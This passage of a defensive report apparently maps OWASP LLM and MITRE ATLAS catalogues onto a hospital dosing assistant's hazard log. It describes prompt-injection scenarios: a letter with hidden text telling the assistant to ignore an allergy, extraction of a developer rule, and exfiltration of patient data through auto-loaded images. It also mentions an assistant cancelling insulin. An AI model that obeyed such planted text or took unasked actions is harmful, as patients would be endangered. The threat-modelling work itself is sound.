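OWASP's much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. It should help a hospital find measures and check whether they satisfy several frameworks at once. It is less suitable for finding duplicate hazards, since one control can protect against very different problems. Access control, for instance, can stop attackers from altering a guideline and from stealing patients' records. The 51 vulnerabilities may also overlap, particularly since OWASP maps its LLM list to its separate list for agents.

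A team could also replace the separate catalogues with a single one. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, NIST and the OWASP lists each cover only part of the risk, and proposes a taxonomy that combines security with safety. This could reduce overlap if the team used nothing else. But suppliers and auditors will probably keep citing the older catalogues, so the team would have one more set of identifiers to match.

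### Whether people classify the same case alike

A crosswalk normally lists one match per entry, so it doesn't show how many people would have chosen a different one. Comparing several crosswalks gives a rough idea.

Published mappings between ATLAS and the OWASP list place hallucination inconsistently. The table by Jedrzejewski and colleagues does not match the ATLAS technique "Discover LLM Hallucination" to overreliance, the OWASP entry that then covered excessive trust in a model's output. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) matches confident false statements to OWASP's misinformation entry and to an ATLAS technique called "Societal Harm". Yet OWASP's scenario about invented package names corresponds most closely to the two ATLAS techniques on hallucination.

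Kiribuchi and colleagues classify attacks that extract a system prompt as prompt injection, whereas Jedrzejewski and colleagues put them beside insecure output handling. OWASP gave system prompt leakage its own entry in 2025.

Some of these matches could mislead a safety analyst. Aydin links excessive agency to prompt injection and jailbreaks, which makes sense when the cause is an attack. An analyst who used this link to define excessive agency would miss hazards that involve no attack, such as an assistant that cancels insulin after misreading an honest letter.

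The disagreements are only weak evidence about how consistently analysts work, because the crosswalks had different purposes and used different editions. A proper test would give the same cases to several people, who would classify them independently. The usual measure for two people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In an invented test, two analysts label 100 cases as either misinformation or prompt injection. Each uses "misinformation" 80 times, and they agree on 80 cases. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. Most of the 80% agreement could come from both analysts' preference for one label.

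A hospital could run such a test on its own log in an afternoon. If the analysts often disagreed, the hospital should not use the labels to count or rank its risks.

### One record per hazard

The simplest protection against double counting is to keep one record per hazard, list the causal scenarios beneath it, and attach catalogue entries to the scenarios as tags. The team rates only the scenarios, not the tags. Disagreements about classification then cause fewer problems, because a scenario can carry both disputed tags without becoming two scenarios.

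The table shows part of the record for H-1. The probabilities are the invented ones from the dosing example.

| Causal scenario | Tags | Possible measure | Probability per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the publisher's dosing table before delivery | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | Compare each table with a trusted copy | 0.0008 |
| A supplier's software update confuses milligrams and micrograms | Supply chain | Test updates on orders with known doses | 0.0002 |
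| Someone in the hospital alters a guideline | Data and model poisoning; RAG Poisoning | A second pharmacist approves every change | 0.0002 |
| The model misstates a correct guideline | Misinformation | Compare the drafted dose with the source | Not yet rated |
| The doctor approves a draft for another patient with the same surname | None | Show the patient's photograph and date of birth | Not yet rated |

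The first three scenarios do not overlap in this example, so the team can add their probabilities to get the correct total of 0.0012. If scenarios can occur together, the team has to subtract the overlap or give a range. Splitting the cases into separate scenarios is usually easier than estimating the overlap between catalogue entries, since even ten entries have 45 pairs to compare.

Safety and security staff should share the hazard log. When either team finds a new cause, it first looks under the relevant hazard for a scenario with the same events in the same part of the system. If there is one, the team adds a tag or a missing detail to it; otherwise, it adds a new scenario. Searching by hazard and component is more reliable than searching for words like "misinformation", which the other team may not have used.

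An auditor may still want to see how the hospital has dealt with each OWASP entry. The team can produce that list by filtering the log by tag. The altered dosing table would appear under both supply chain and poisoning, which is harmless as long as nobody adds up the rows.

If hidden text in a letter could lead to both H-1 and H-3, the team should describe that scenario once and link it to both hazards. The scenario's probability counts towards each hazard, but the team can't add the totals for H-1 and H-3 to find how often something goes wrong, because a single letter could cause both.

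## Keeping the hazard log traceable when catalogues change

An auditor who filters the hospital's log by tag gets a useful list only if each tag still leads to the entry the analyst read. Publishers often revise their catalogues, and may reuse an old number for a different entry, rename an entry or change what it covers. Their release notes and past editions show what they changed, but not how often those changes have caused errors in hazard logs.

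### What LLM06 has meant

The numbers in the OWASP LLM list are ranks, so "LLM06" means only that an entry came sixth. In the 2023 edition, LLM06 was disclosure of sensitive information. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* reported that this entry rose to second place in 2025. Excessive agency took sixth place that year, and unbounded consumption took it in 2026. OWASP has also reassigned the other numbers near the top, except for LLM01.

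| Number | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure output handling | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Model denial of service | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
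| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |

Suppose the hospital's log contains the line "LLM06: reviewed, no action needed". If the analyst used the 2023 list, they considered leaks of patient data (H-3). If they used the 2025 list, they considered whether the assistant could do too much, such as cancel an order for insulin. A new safety officer who looks up the number in the 2026 list will think somebody has checked what happens when the server is overloaded.

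Since 2025, OWASP's full identifiers have included the year, as in "LLM06:2025", and analysts should copy them whole. The date an analyst read the list is not enough to identify the edition. According to DeepStrike's *OWASP LLM Top 10 vulnerabilities*, OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026, three months after the new edition came out.

### Why a change of rank is not a change of risk

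Eight of the ten entries changed places between 2025 and 2026, but none of these moves altered the hospital's assistant. OWASP bases the order mainly on a vote of practitioners, with some weight for incident data, and both cover many organisations. Ranks are also relative, so when excessive agency rose from sixth to third, it pushed supply chain risks and poisoning down a place each, even if neither had become rarer.

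An entry can fall in rank while its scope widens. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth, the largest fall on the list, but Invicti reports that OWASP extended it to programs that automatically load outside material mentioned in a model's output. If the hospital's approval screen loads images automatically, a manipulated draft could contain an image address that includes the patient's details. Opening the draft would then send those details to the attacker's server, which is H-3. A team that lowered its rating because of the new rank would have missed the change in scope that matters to the hospital.

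The reasons for a move are still worth reading. Invicti attributes the rise of unbounded consumption partly to models that reason at length, because one crafted request to such a model can cost far more than before. If the hospital's vendor has switched to such a model, the hospital should reconsider how easily the drafts could be delayed, and the vendor's change would be the reason for any new rating.

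### The growth of ATLAS

ATLAS had 30 techniques in an early edition, according to its release notes, MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). By version 5.0.0, in September 2025, MITRE counted 66. The count for version 5.1.0 comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. The latest available count comes from an index of the May 2026 data file from MITRE (2026).

| Edition | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
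|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2.0 (October 2021) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | 101 | Not given | Not given |

The 101 techniques probably do not include sub-techniques, since the two together already came to 140 in November 2025.

Totals are a poor guide to what has changed. ATLAS had 16 tactics in 2021 and has 16 now, but the records behind them have changed. MITRE took 14 of the original tactics from ATT&CK, and the creation dates in its current file show that it made its own records for 14 of the present tactics between January 2022 and October 2025. The catalogue's threefold growth partly reflects how much work MITRE and its partners have done, so it does not mean that AI systems have become three times as dangerous. Cunningham and Dotter credit one joint project with more than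 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

Version 5.0.0 also introduced the maturity grade, so a team that dismissed an attack in 2024 because it had only worked in a laboratory can now check the attack's grade. The grade of a technique doesn't always apply to its sub-techniques. For example, MITRE gives "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" the highest grade, Realized, but gives its sub-technique for data sets the middle grade, Demonstrated.

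In the same version, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and listed it as an update to an existing technique. An analyst who had recorded only the old title could find nothing in the new version and assume that MITRE had withdrawn the technique. In the OWASP list, the titles mostly stay the same from one edition to the next, but the numbers change. A log therefore needs both the identifier and the title.

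### A reused identifier, a correction and a dated crosswalk

MITRE doesn't always keep identifiers stable either. In version 19 of ATT&CK, published in April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of a security product, explains that Stealth now has the old identifier, TA0005, and Defense Impairment has a new one, TA0112.

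The difference matters in the hospital if someone alters a guideline and then switches off the record of who changed which file. Before the split, an analyst would have tagged this attack TA0005. It now belongs under TA0112, Defense Impairment, which MITRE uses for attacks that interfere with monitoring and other defences. Anyone who looks up TA0005 today will read about an attacker who hides from the record and leaves it running. An alarm that sounds when the record stops would catch an attacker who switches it off, but not one who hides from it.

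ATLAS does not reflect the split. Its July 2026 file still has a tactic called Defense Evasion that refers to TA0005, which ATT&CK now calls Stealth. The match is tolerable despite the different names, because the ATLAS description is also about avoiding detection.

Some revisions need no analysis. NIST published the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025 and replaced the PDF on 1 April to update the authors' affiliations and improve the descriptions of figures for readers who can't see them. On 3 June it posted a notice of an error on preliminary page x that it may correct in a later revision. Both versions of the PDF have the same document number, so only the date consulted helps a reader tell which one an analyst used. The notice is on the taxonomy's web page, so someone working from a saved copy of the PDF won't see it.

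Crosswalks also go out of date, because a revision to either catalogue can break a match. In the 2025 edition of its LLM list, OWASP put links to other frameworks under each entry. Invicti reports that for 2026 OWASP moved them to one appendix, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks and names the version of each framework OWASP used. The nine include NIST, ATLAS, CWE and OWASP's own list for agents (OWASP, 2026). The matches can still become outdated, but the version numbers let an analyst see when OWASP matched a risk to an older version of ATLAS and look up what MITRE has changed since.

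### The fields a log needs

The team keeps one record per hazard and attaches catalogue entries to the scenarios as tags, so the edition details should be recorded in the tag. Seven fields are enough for another analyst to find the same text and understand how the team interpreted it.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | The full name, since OWASP alone publishes several lists |
| Edition | The year or version, such as 2026, 2026.07 or v19.1 |
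| Identifier | The complete identifier, including any year |
| Title | The title as it stood in that edition |
| Date consulted | The day on which the analyst read the entry |
| Relation to the hazard | The scenario and hazard concerned, and whether the entry is an attacker's action, a standing condition, a deviation, a missing control or only preparation |
| Decision and reason | Applicable, not applicable or undecided, with the facts about the system that support this |

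Dates can't replace the edition field, because the May and July 2026 editions of ATLAS both give 27 May 2026 as the date of last modification. Dates on individual entries are not much more reliable. The first seven techniques and sub-techniques in the July file all have that same date, which suggests an edit to the whole file rather than seven separate rewrites. MITRE also gives each ATLAS entry a second identifier, a long code called a UUID, which a team that compares editions by computer should store too.

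The last two fields take the most thought, because no publisher can fill them in for a particular hospital. Teams will also be tempted to leave them blank when an entry doesn't apply. If the team doesn't record a reason, a later analyst can't tell whether it rejected the entry or never read it.

MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101), for example, describes attackers who use an agent's tools to destroy data. The hospital could record it as not applicable because the assistant can only search guidelines and draft orders. With that reason in the log, rather than just "not relevant", reviewers can see that they should reopen the decision if the assistant gets a tool that can delete or change records.

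The team should not mark an entry as not applicable just because a safeguard exists, since the attack is still possible if the safeguard fails. The scenario should stay under its hazard, with the safeguard listed beside it. Entries that don't apply have no scenario to be recorded under, so the team should keep them in a separate list with the same seven fields.

### An update procedure

When a new edition appears, the team saves a copy next to the old one and lists the differences. MITRE supplies a machine-readable change log for ATT&CK, and the ATLAS updates page names new and revised techniques. The team then sorts the differences by kind, because a new name and a new scope require very different amounts of work. No publisher prescribes the treatment below, and it is untested.

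| Change | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Addition | Traces the entry through the system, then attaches it to a scenario, writes a new scenario or adds it to the list of entries that don't apply |
| Renaming | Compares the descriptions and, if they match, adds the new title beside the old one |
| Split | Assigns each scenario under the old entry to whichever new entry fits it |
| Merger | Replaces the old tags with the new one and leaves the scenarios separate |
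| Withdrawal | Follows the replacement if there is one; otherwise marks the tag as withdrawn and keeps the scenario |
| Change of scope | Reopens every decision about the entry, including decisions that it did not apply |
| Change of rank, or a correction of form | Notes the change and leaves scenarios and ratings alone |

Old tags should stay in the log, marked as superseded, so that a reader can still follow a report from an earlier year.

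Publishers often change an entry's scope when they rename it. MITRE replaced "plugin" with the broader word "tool" in one technique's name, so an analyst should read both the old and new descriptions before treating the change as cosmetic.

When a catalogue splits an entry, a team can easily make the mistake of attaching both new entries to every scenario that had the old one. If the hospital did this with Stealth and Defense Impairment, its log would wrongly show that it had analysed two attacks when it had analysed one. If all the team's scenarios fit the same new entry, the team should trace the other as it would an addition to the catalogue.

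When a catalogue merges techniques, a team may be tempted to combine scenarios that need different measures. In ATT&CK v19, MITRE revoked two techniques for industrial control systems, Default Credentials and Hardcoded Credentials, and replaced them with sub-techniques of a new one, Insecure Credentials. A team that tags scenarios by technique but not sub-technique now has one tag for both. But a hospital can change an infusion pump's default password itself, while it usually needs the manufacturer to remove a password written into the software. MITRE also put false commands and false reports under one technique, Unauthorized Message. In STPA, a command is a control action and a report is feedback, so they belong on different arrows of the control structure diagram.

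MITRE's release notes describe three kinds of withdrawal. MITRE revokes an entry when another replaces it, deprecates one that it no longer uses and has not replaced, and removes deleted entries from the data altogether. Withdrawing an entry does not make the related causal scenario impossible. In version 20, published in October 2026, MITRE restored a technique for delivering malicious mobile apps that it had last included in version 11. A team that had erased the related scenarios when the entry disappeared would have had to write them again.

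### One record from 2025 to 2026

The hospital's entry on leaked instructions is a good test of the procedure because OWASP changed the number, title and scope of the corresponding catalogue entry at the same time. The hospital's details are again invented.

In 2025 the entry was LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* summarises it as a risk that concerns system prompts or instructions. The hospital's analyst read the assistant's system prompt, found only rules about the layout of a draft, and decided that the entry did not apply, because an outsider could do no harm by learning, for example, that doses appear in bold.

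In 2026 the entry became LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure. According to Invicti, it now covers everything the model receives that the user can't see, including tool descriptions, retrieved text and developers' instructions. The old decision was correct for the system prompt, but nobody had looked at the other hidden content the entry now covers.

The analyst therefore reopens the decision and asks the vendor for a complete list of the hidden material. It has four parts:

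- The system prompt still contains only layout rules, so the earlier reasoning stands.
- The description of the search tool gives the names of its settings, and the analyst finds no use for these in an attack on a patient.
- The retrieved passages come from the shared guideline folder. The log already has a scenario for a stray password there, which ends in H-3, so the analyst adds a tag to it.
- A developer's instruction tells the assistant to trust the most recent document when two documents disagree. An attacker who knew this could put a recent date on the letter that tells the assistant to ignore a penicillin allergy.

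The fourth finding makes an existing scenario easier to carry out. An employee at another hospital that uses the same product might extract the instruction and pass it to whoever writes the letter. The analyst records this as a condition in the hidden-text scenario, which leads to H-1.

| Field | Old tag | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications |
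| Edition | 2025 | 2026 |
| Identifier | LLM07:2025 | LLM08:2026 |
| Title | System Prompt Leakage | Hidden Context Exposure |
| Date consulted | 12 May 2025 | 17 August 2026 |
| Relation to the hazard | None | Condition in the hidden-text scenario (H-1) and in the stray-password scenario (H-3) |
| Decision and reason | Not applicable: the system prompt contains only layout rules | Applicable: the rule about recent documents helps an attacker, and retrieved text may include a password |
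| Status | Superseded on 17 August 2026 | Current |

Matching the entries by number would have given the wrong result, because the analyst would have moved "not applicable" to LLM07:2026 and ruled out misinformation. An analyst who treated the change as a renaming would have found the right entry, but would also have gone wrong by copying the old decision without asking about the rule.

The rating of the hidden-text scenario may have to go up, although the risk to patients was no lower in July than in August. The rule was already there, and the new edition led the analyst to find it. The log should record this as the reason for any increase, since a reader might otherwise look for a change in the assistant or a wave of attacks.

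OWASP now advises designers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden context, so the hospital shouldn't count the secrecy of the rule as protection. Requiring a pharmacist to confirm any change to an allergy record would help even if the attacker knew how the assistant resolves conflicts.

### Monthly releases and frozen baselines

New versions of ATLAS now appear monthly, while major versions of ATT&CK still appear about every six months and editions of the LLM list appear a year or more apart. A team that started again with each release would spend much of its time repeating the analysis. Going through 101 techniques takes almost 34 hours, at five minutes per technique for each of the hospital's four flows.

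Reading only the changes takes much less time. ATLAS gained 35 techniques between September 2025 and May 2026. Working through them at the same pace would take under 12 hours, or about an hour and a half a month on average, though 18 of the 35 were added by November. The estimate leaves out sub-techniques, revised descriptions and the time of doctors and pharmacists, so the actual work would take longer.

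Even so, a hospital may not want its references to change every month. During a six-month clinical trial of the assistant, for example, the vendor, the hospital and an outside assessor all need to discuss the same entries. They can agree on a frozen baseline, citing fixed editions such as ATLAS 2026.07 and the 2026 LLM list until a set date. Past editions of ATT&CK are still available through MITRE's *Version History*, which links to preserved copies of the website, but it is safest for the team to keep its own copy of everything it cites.

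Elastic's product offers only ATT&CK v19 when someone creates or edits a custom detection rule, so a team whose baseline is v18 has to keep its v18 tags somewhere else.

A freeze is defensible if the assistant stays the same, the end date is firm and someone still reads the monthly release notes to decide whether anything is too urgent to wait. MITRE has begun to publish rapid reports on major AI security incidents, which could prompt an earlier review. The freeze should apply only to the catalogue references, so if a nurse notices in the third month that the approval screen cuts off the end of a line, the team still adds the scenario that day.

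A freeze stops being justified when the system changes. If the vendor gives the assistant a tool that can delete orders, the decision about AML.T0101 no longer holds, and the hospital has to reopen it before doctors use the new tool, even if the freeze has months left.

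## Experiments and interviews with analysts who use catalogues

Keeping up with new editions of a catalogue takes hours of an analyst's time, so a hospital would want evidence that catalogues help people find problems. The most direct evidence comes from air traffic management, where researchers gave a threat catalogue to some analysts and not to others. A few other experiments compare versions of STRIDE. Almost all of this work concerns conventional systems, and the groups of participants are small.

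### Catalogues in air traffic management

*The role of catalogues of threats and security controls* (De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of whether people without security expertise could do as well with a catalogue as security experts did without one. *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Labunets, 2016) describes the design in detail. The participants were 15 professionals from Italian air traffic management companies, who came for free training in SecRAM, a security risk assessment method used in their industry. They had to find threats to a remotely operated control tower, and security controls against those threats. Controllers in such a tower direct traffic at a distant airport using cameras and other sensors instead of looking out of the window.

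Each of the fifteen professionals worked alone. The five without a catalogue all knew about security. Of the ten with a catalogue, four knew about security and six did not. Five of the ten used an aviation catalogue with 32 threats and 51 controls in 155 pages. The other five used a general catalogue from the German Federal Office for Information Security, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls in about 2,500 pages. The general catalogue includes human error and technical failure as well as deliberate acts.

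The researchers also gave the task to 18 master's students, who worked in nine pairs. Five pairs used the aviation catalogue and four used the general one.

Independent specialists from the industry rated the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A result was good if its threats and controls were specific to the tower, and poor otherwise. The researchers did not count threats, because a participant could copy any number of irrelevant ones from a catalogue. Questionnaires measured how useful and easy participants found the method.

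| Comparison | Average rating of threats | Average rating of controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student pairs: aviation catalogue (5) or general catalogue (4) | 3.33 or 3.08 | 3.27 or 3.58 | No significant difference |
| Professionals with security knowledge: catalogue (4) or none (5) | 4.12 or 2.80 | 3.75 or 2.80 | Significantly better with a catalogue |
| Professionals: no security knowledge but a catalogue (6), or security knowledge but no catalogue (5) | 2.50 or 2.80 | 2.50 or 2.80 | Inconclusive |

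De Gramatica and colleagues concluded from the last comparison that the non-experts' threats and controls were "of the same quality" as the experts'. The difference of 0.3 points was not significant, but with groups of five and six people, only a very large difference is likely to be significant. To show that two groups performed equally well, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference bigger than some margin. Labunets set the margin at 0.7 points, and the p-values were 0.15 for threats and 0.12 for controls, both above the 0.05 threshold for a convincing result. The non-experts could therefore have been worse by more than 0.7 points. Both groups' averages were also between "poor" and "fair", so equal scores would not show that the non-experts did well.

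The clearest result is the benefit for people with security knowledge, but it depends on nine people. There are 126 ways to divide nine people into groups of four and five, so even if everyone in one group outscored everyone in the other, the exact two-sided p-value would be 2/126, or about 0.016. The reported values of 0.02 and 0.03 are therefore close to the lowest that the experiment could produce. The researchers made six comparisons between these two groups. The usual strict correction would require a p-value below 0.008, which groups of this size cannot reach. Labunets mentions random assignment for the students but not for the professionals, so the four people with catalogues may have been better analysts.

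Neither experiment shows whether a catalogue helps people who know little about security, because every such participant had one. The six professionals might have done as well or as badly without it. The figures do suggest that a catalogue doesn't replace security knowledge. Among participants with a catalogue, the average rating for threats was 4.12 for those with security knowledge and 2.50 for those without. A hospital would therefore be taking a risk if it gave its pharmacists the OWASP list and left the security specialist out of the meeting.

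### One set of experiments in four publications

*A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 experts and experiments with 18 students and 15 professionals. The experiments are the same ones reported in the 2016 thesis, with the same participants, control tower and average ratings. Labunets states that the relevant chapter of the thesis had partly appeared in two 2015 papers, the one by De Gramatica and colleagues and *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?* (Labunets, Paci and Massacci, 2015). Citing all four publications as separate studies would therefore count the same experiments more than once.

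The conclusions changed. In 2023, the researchers said their comparison of non-experts with catalogues and experts without them was inconclusive and would need a bigger sample. It therefore did not support their claim that these non-experts would perform about as well as the experts.

The claim for novices was that students would produce better results with the aviation catalogue than with the general one, and would prefer it. The students did consider the aviation catalogue more useful, rating it 3.64 out of 5 on average for finding threats, against 3.07 for the general one, but their results were no better. A team's liking for its catalogue is therefore not a sign that it is finding more threats. The 2015 paper on the students also reports that they found the aviation catalogue easier to use, whereas the 2023 article reports that the two were equally easy.

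Labunets and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a catalogue for the relevant industry is the second-best option when security expertise is expensive. This may be true, but supporting it would require comparing non-experts with and without a catalogue, which their experiments didn't do.

Studies of related reference material have had mixed results. Labunets and colleagues cite a study in which software designers with limited security expertise used security patterns, which are standard solutions to common problems, but did not produce more secure designs. Labunets also cites an experiment on software requirements such as speed and reliability, in which people who combined a catalogue with a systematic method did significantly better than people who had only one of the two. The second result fits the advice to use a catalogue alongside STPA or a threat model.

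### How people used the catalogues

The participants' comments help to explain the ratings. One user of the aviation catalogue read only the titles and found that they gave enough content. This could work less well with the AI catalogues, whose titles are often narrower or vaguer than the entries. Another participant noticed that the aviation catalogue repeated many threats. A participant who worked without a catalogue saw nearby users of the general catalogue get lost in its pages and keep returning with "the same two or three items".

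One assessor rated the best professional's threats as excellent, partly because only that analysis included a threat specific to air traffic management (loss of aircraft separation). In STPA, loss of separation is a hazard rather than a threat. The other professionals also worked in the industry, most with at least five years' work experience, yet by the assessor's account none mentioned the hazard their industry tries hardest to prevent. The task may have led them to think about security and leave safety aside.

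The experimenters had also analysed the tower's assets in advance and gave everyone the results, so the ratings measure only how well people found threats to assets already identified. Hazard analysts have to do that asset analysis themselves.

The ratings are uncertain because the three assessors agreed only moderately. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.45 for threats and 0.47 for controls. The assessors also expected more from professionals than from students, so the students' higher averages do not show that they did better than the professionals who lacked security knowledge.

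### What experienced analysts recommend

The 20 experts in the interviews belonged to a European working group on air traffic security. They had worked for 17.5 years on average, including seven in risk assessment. The researchers divided them into four groups of five and spent about half an hour with each group discussing what makes a risk assessment method succeed.

Some analysts wanted to start from a comprehensive catalogue and let people add further threats to it. Others preferred to think first. One said that the catalogue "should be used after the brainstorming", to check that nothing was missing, and another agreed that it was more useful afterwards. From these comments, Labunets and colleagues developed the idea that novices use catalogues to find threats, while experts use them to check their own ideas and agree on terms.

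The experts' preference supports working backward from losses before checking the catalogue, but none of the experiments compared this order with the reverse. In the thesis, Labunets used the interviews to build a theory of how catalogues help. The 2023 article presents three hypotheses about success factors and uses the same interviews to support them, so the evidence for the theory is partly circular.

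*Check, Check, Check, We Got Those* (Bergström, Lundgren and colleagues, 2023) also studied the use of catalogues in information security risk management, through 19 interviews. The quotation in the title sounds like someone ticking off a list, which is close to the use the air traffic experts recommended. Interviews are a good way to learn about such habits, but they can't reliably show whether a catalogue makes an analysis more complete, because analysts can't report hazards they never noticed.

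### Two ways of applying STRIDE

Analysts can apply STRIDE's six categories to each element of a data-flow diagram (STRIDE-per-element) or to each exchange between elements, such as a device sending a command to a gateway (STRIDE-per-interaction). In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared the two variants in an experiment with 45 master's students, who worked in 22 teams, mostly pairs. The teams drew a diagram of a home monitoring system and listed the threats to it. An earlier experiment had made the same comparison with 110 students, who worked in larger teams and had about twice as long.

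Mbaka and Tuma measured precision, the share of a team's reported threats that were correct, and productivity, the number of correct threats per hour.

| Average per team | Earlier experiment: element | Earlier experiment: interaction | Replication: element | Replication: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.33 | 5.90 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
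| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The per-element teams did slightly better in the earlier experiment and slightly worse in the replication, but none of the differences was significant. Mbaka and Tuma also tested for equivalence, with margins of 0.5 correct threats per hour and five percentage points of precision, but could not establish it. It is therefore still unclear whether the choice between the two variants matters.

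Results varied widely between teams in the replication. Two teams found no correct threats, while two others found ten. One team reported 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong. In total, the 22 teams reported 353 threats, of which only 123 were correct. Some of the errors were incomplete answers, since Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the team left out its description. Even so, a hospital that relied on beginners would need someone to check their list before it went into the hazard log.

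As in the earlier experiment, the teams found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of the other four kinds. Having all six categories in front of them evidently did not lead the students to cover them equally well. Analysts who miss repudiation in the hospital would not ask whether anyone can tell who changed a guideline.

Recall, the share of the real problems that a team finds, is the most important measure for safety. The earlier experiment had found a significant difference in recall between the two variants, but Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall. A team with perfect precision could have found one real threat and missed twenty. Every team in the replication used STRIDE, so the results don't show whether STRIDE is better than an unstructured discussion.

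### Long and short lists of threats

In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) observed two teams of industrial experts, seven people in all, analysing a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. One team used STRIDE-per-element and ranked the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, an extended version in which analysts first decide which assets matter most, then skip parts of the diagram that do not affect those assets. Each team had six hours.

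| | STRIDE | eSTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| Threats with too little detail to assess | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats of high priority | 4 | 8 |

The STRIDE team's list was twice as long but contained one fewer correct threat. A typical vague entry was "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had not worked out how anyone could hack the phone. For the same threat, the eSTRIDE team specified which data an attacker could collect and what the data would give access to. It had also found attack scenarios for eight of the 15 vague threats, but judged the scenarios infeasible.

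The number of entries in a hazard log is therefore a poor measure of the analysis behind it. Tuma and colleagues give both teams a precision of 1 because neither documented a threat that was definitely wrong, but they left the 15 vague threats out of that calculation. If those threats counted as errors, the STRIDE team's precision would be 12/27, or 0.44, about the same as the students' average in the replication. Precision figures are hard to compare between studies unless the researchers treat incomplete answers the same way.

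The two lists also give a rough idea of how much each team missed. Only six correct threats appeared on both lists, so the teams found 19 different ones between them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula works for lists of threats:

N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 13) / 6 = 26

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of threats that each team found, and m is the number that both found. The estimate suggests there were about seven more threats that neither team found. It assumes the teams worked independently and all threats were equally easy to find. Some threats are obvious to everyone, which makes the estimate too low, but the eSTRIDE team deliberately skipped some parts of the system, which makes it too high. Still, an experienced team can evidently miss many threats in six hours. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early and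 overlooked four high-priority threats.

Only one team used each method, so differences between the teams could also be due to the people in them. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member and relied more on its domain expert, whereas the STRIDE team relied more on written material. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how the teams worked. They also observed arguments about whether a threat was spoofing, tampering or repudiation.

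### Checking threats with a diagram or a language model

After a catalogue lookup, someone has to decide which of the possible threats are real. In the CISAF study of a university's computing facility, the reviewer rejected more than half of a language model's warnings. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) designed an experiment on this task. Their paper, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, is a registered report, which sets out the design before the main data collection.

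Participants read descriptions of two ordinary software tasks and a list of threats to each. Half of the threats are realistic and half are bogus. In one bogus threat, an attacker without privileges adds code to a project on GitHub, which the site's protection rules would prevent. One group receives a data-flow diagram, another uses ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, a third has both and a fourth has neither. The researchers count how many realistic threats each person accepts and how many bogus ones they reject. They expect people who trust the model's first answer to accept more bogus threats.

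Mbaka and Tuma used a pilot with 41 master's students to improve the design, and planned to recruit professionals for the main experiment. The registered report was written before that experiment, so it does not show whether a diagram or a language model helps professionals. Unlike the catalogue experiments, the design includes a group without any aid, which is an important improvement. It also counts realistic threats that people wrongly reject. In a hazard log, rejecting a real threat is usually a worse mistake than keeping a false one, because people may never look at the rejected threat again.

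### Recent work on AI systems

Several recent papers apply these catalogues to AI systems, but they do not compare analysts who have a catalogue with analysts who do not. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) examines a healthcare assistant built on a language model, much like the hospital's. The researchers first applied STRIDE to each element of the assistant's data-flow diagram. They then combined entries from ATLAS and the OWASP LLM list with conventional threats, and assigned the results to eight security boundaries in the system. The study shows that specialists can use the catalogues together on a realistic system, but not what they would have missed without ATLAS or whether a hospital's own staff could do the same.

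*LLM in the Middle* (2025) also combines STRIDE with OWASP's categories, and its severity scores depend on the system being assessed. One threat, "token wasting", makes an application use up computing resources. The researchers scored it higher in a particular scenario than in a general description, because the attacker in that scenario needed no special privileges. An analyst who copied the general score into a hazard log for that scenario would have underestimated the threat.

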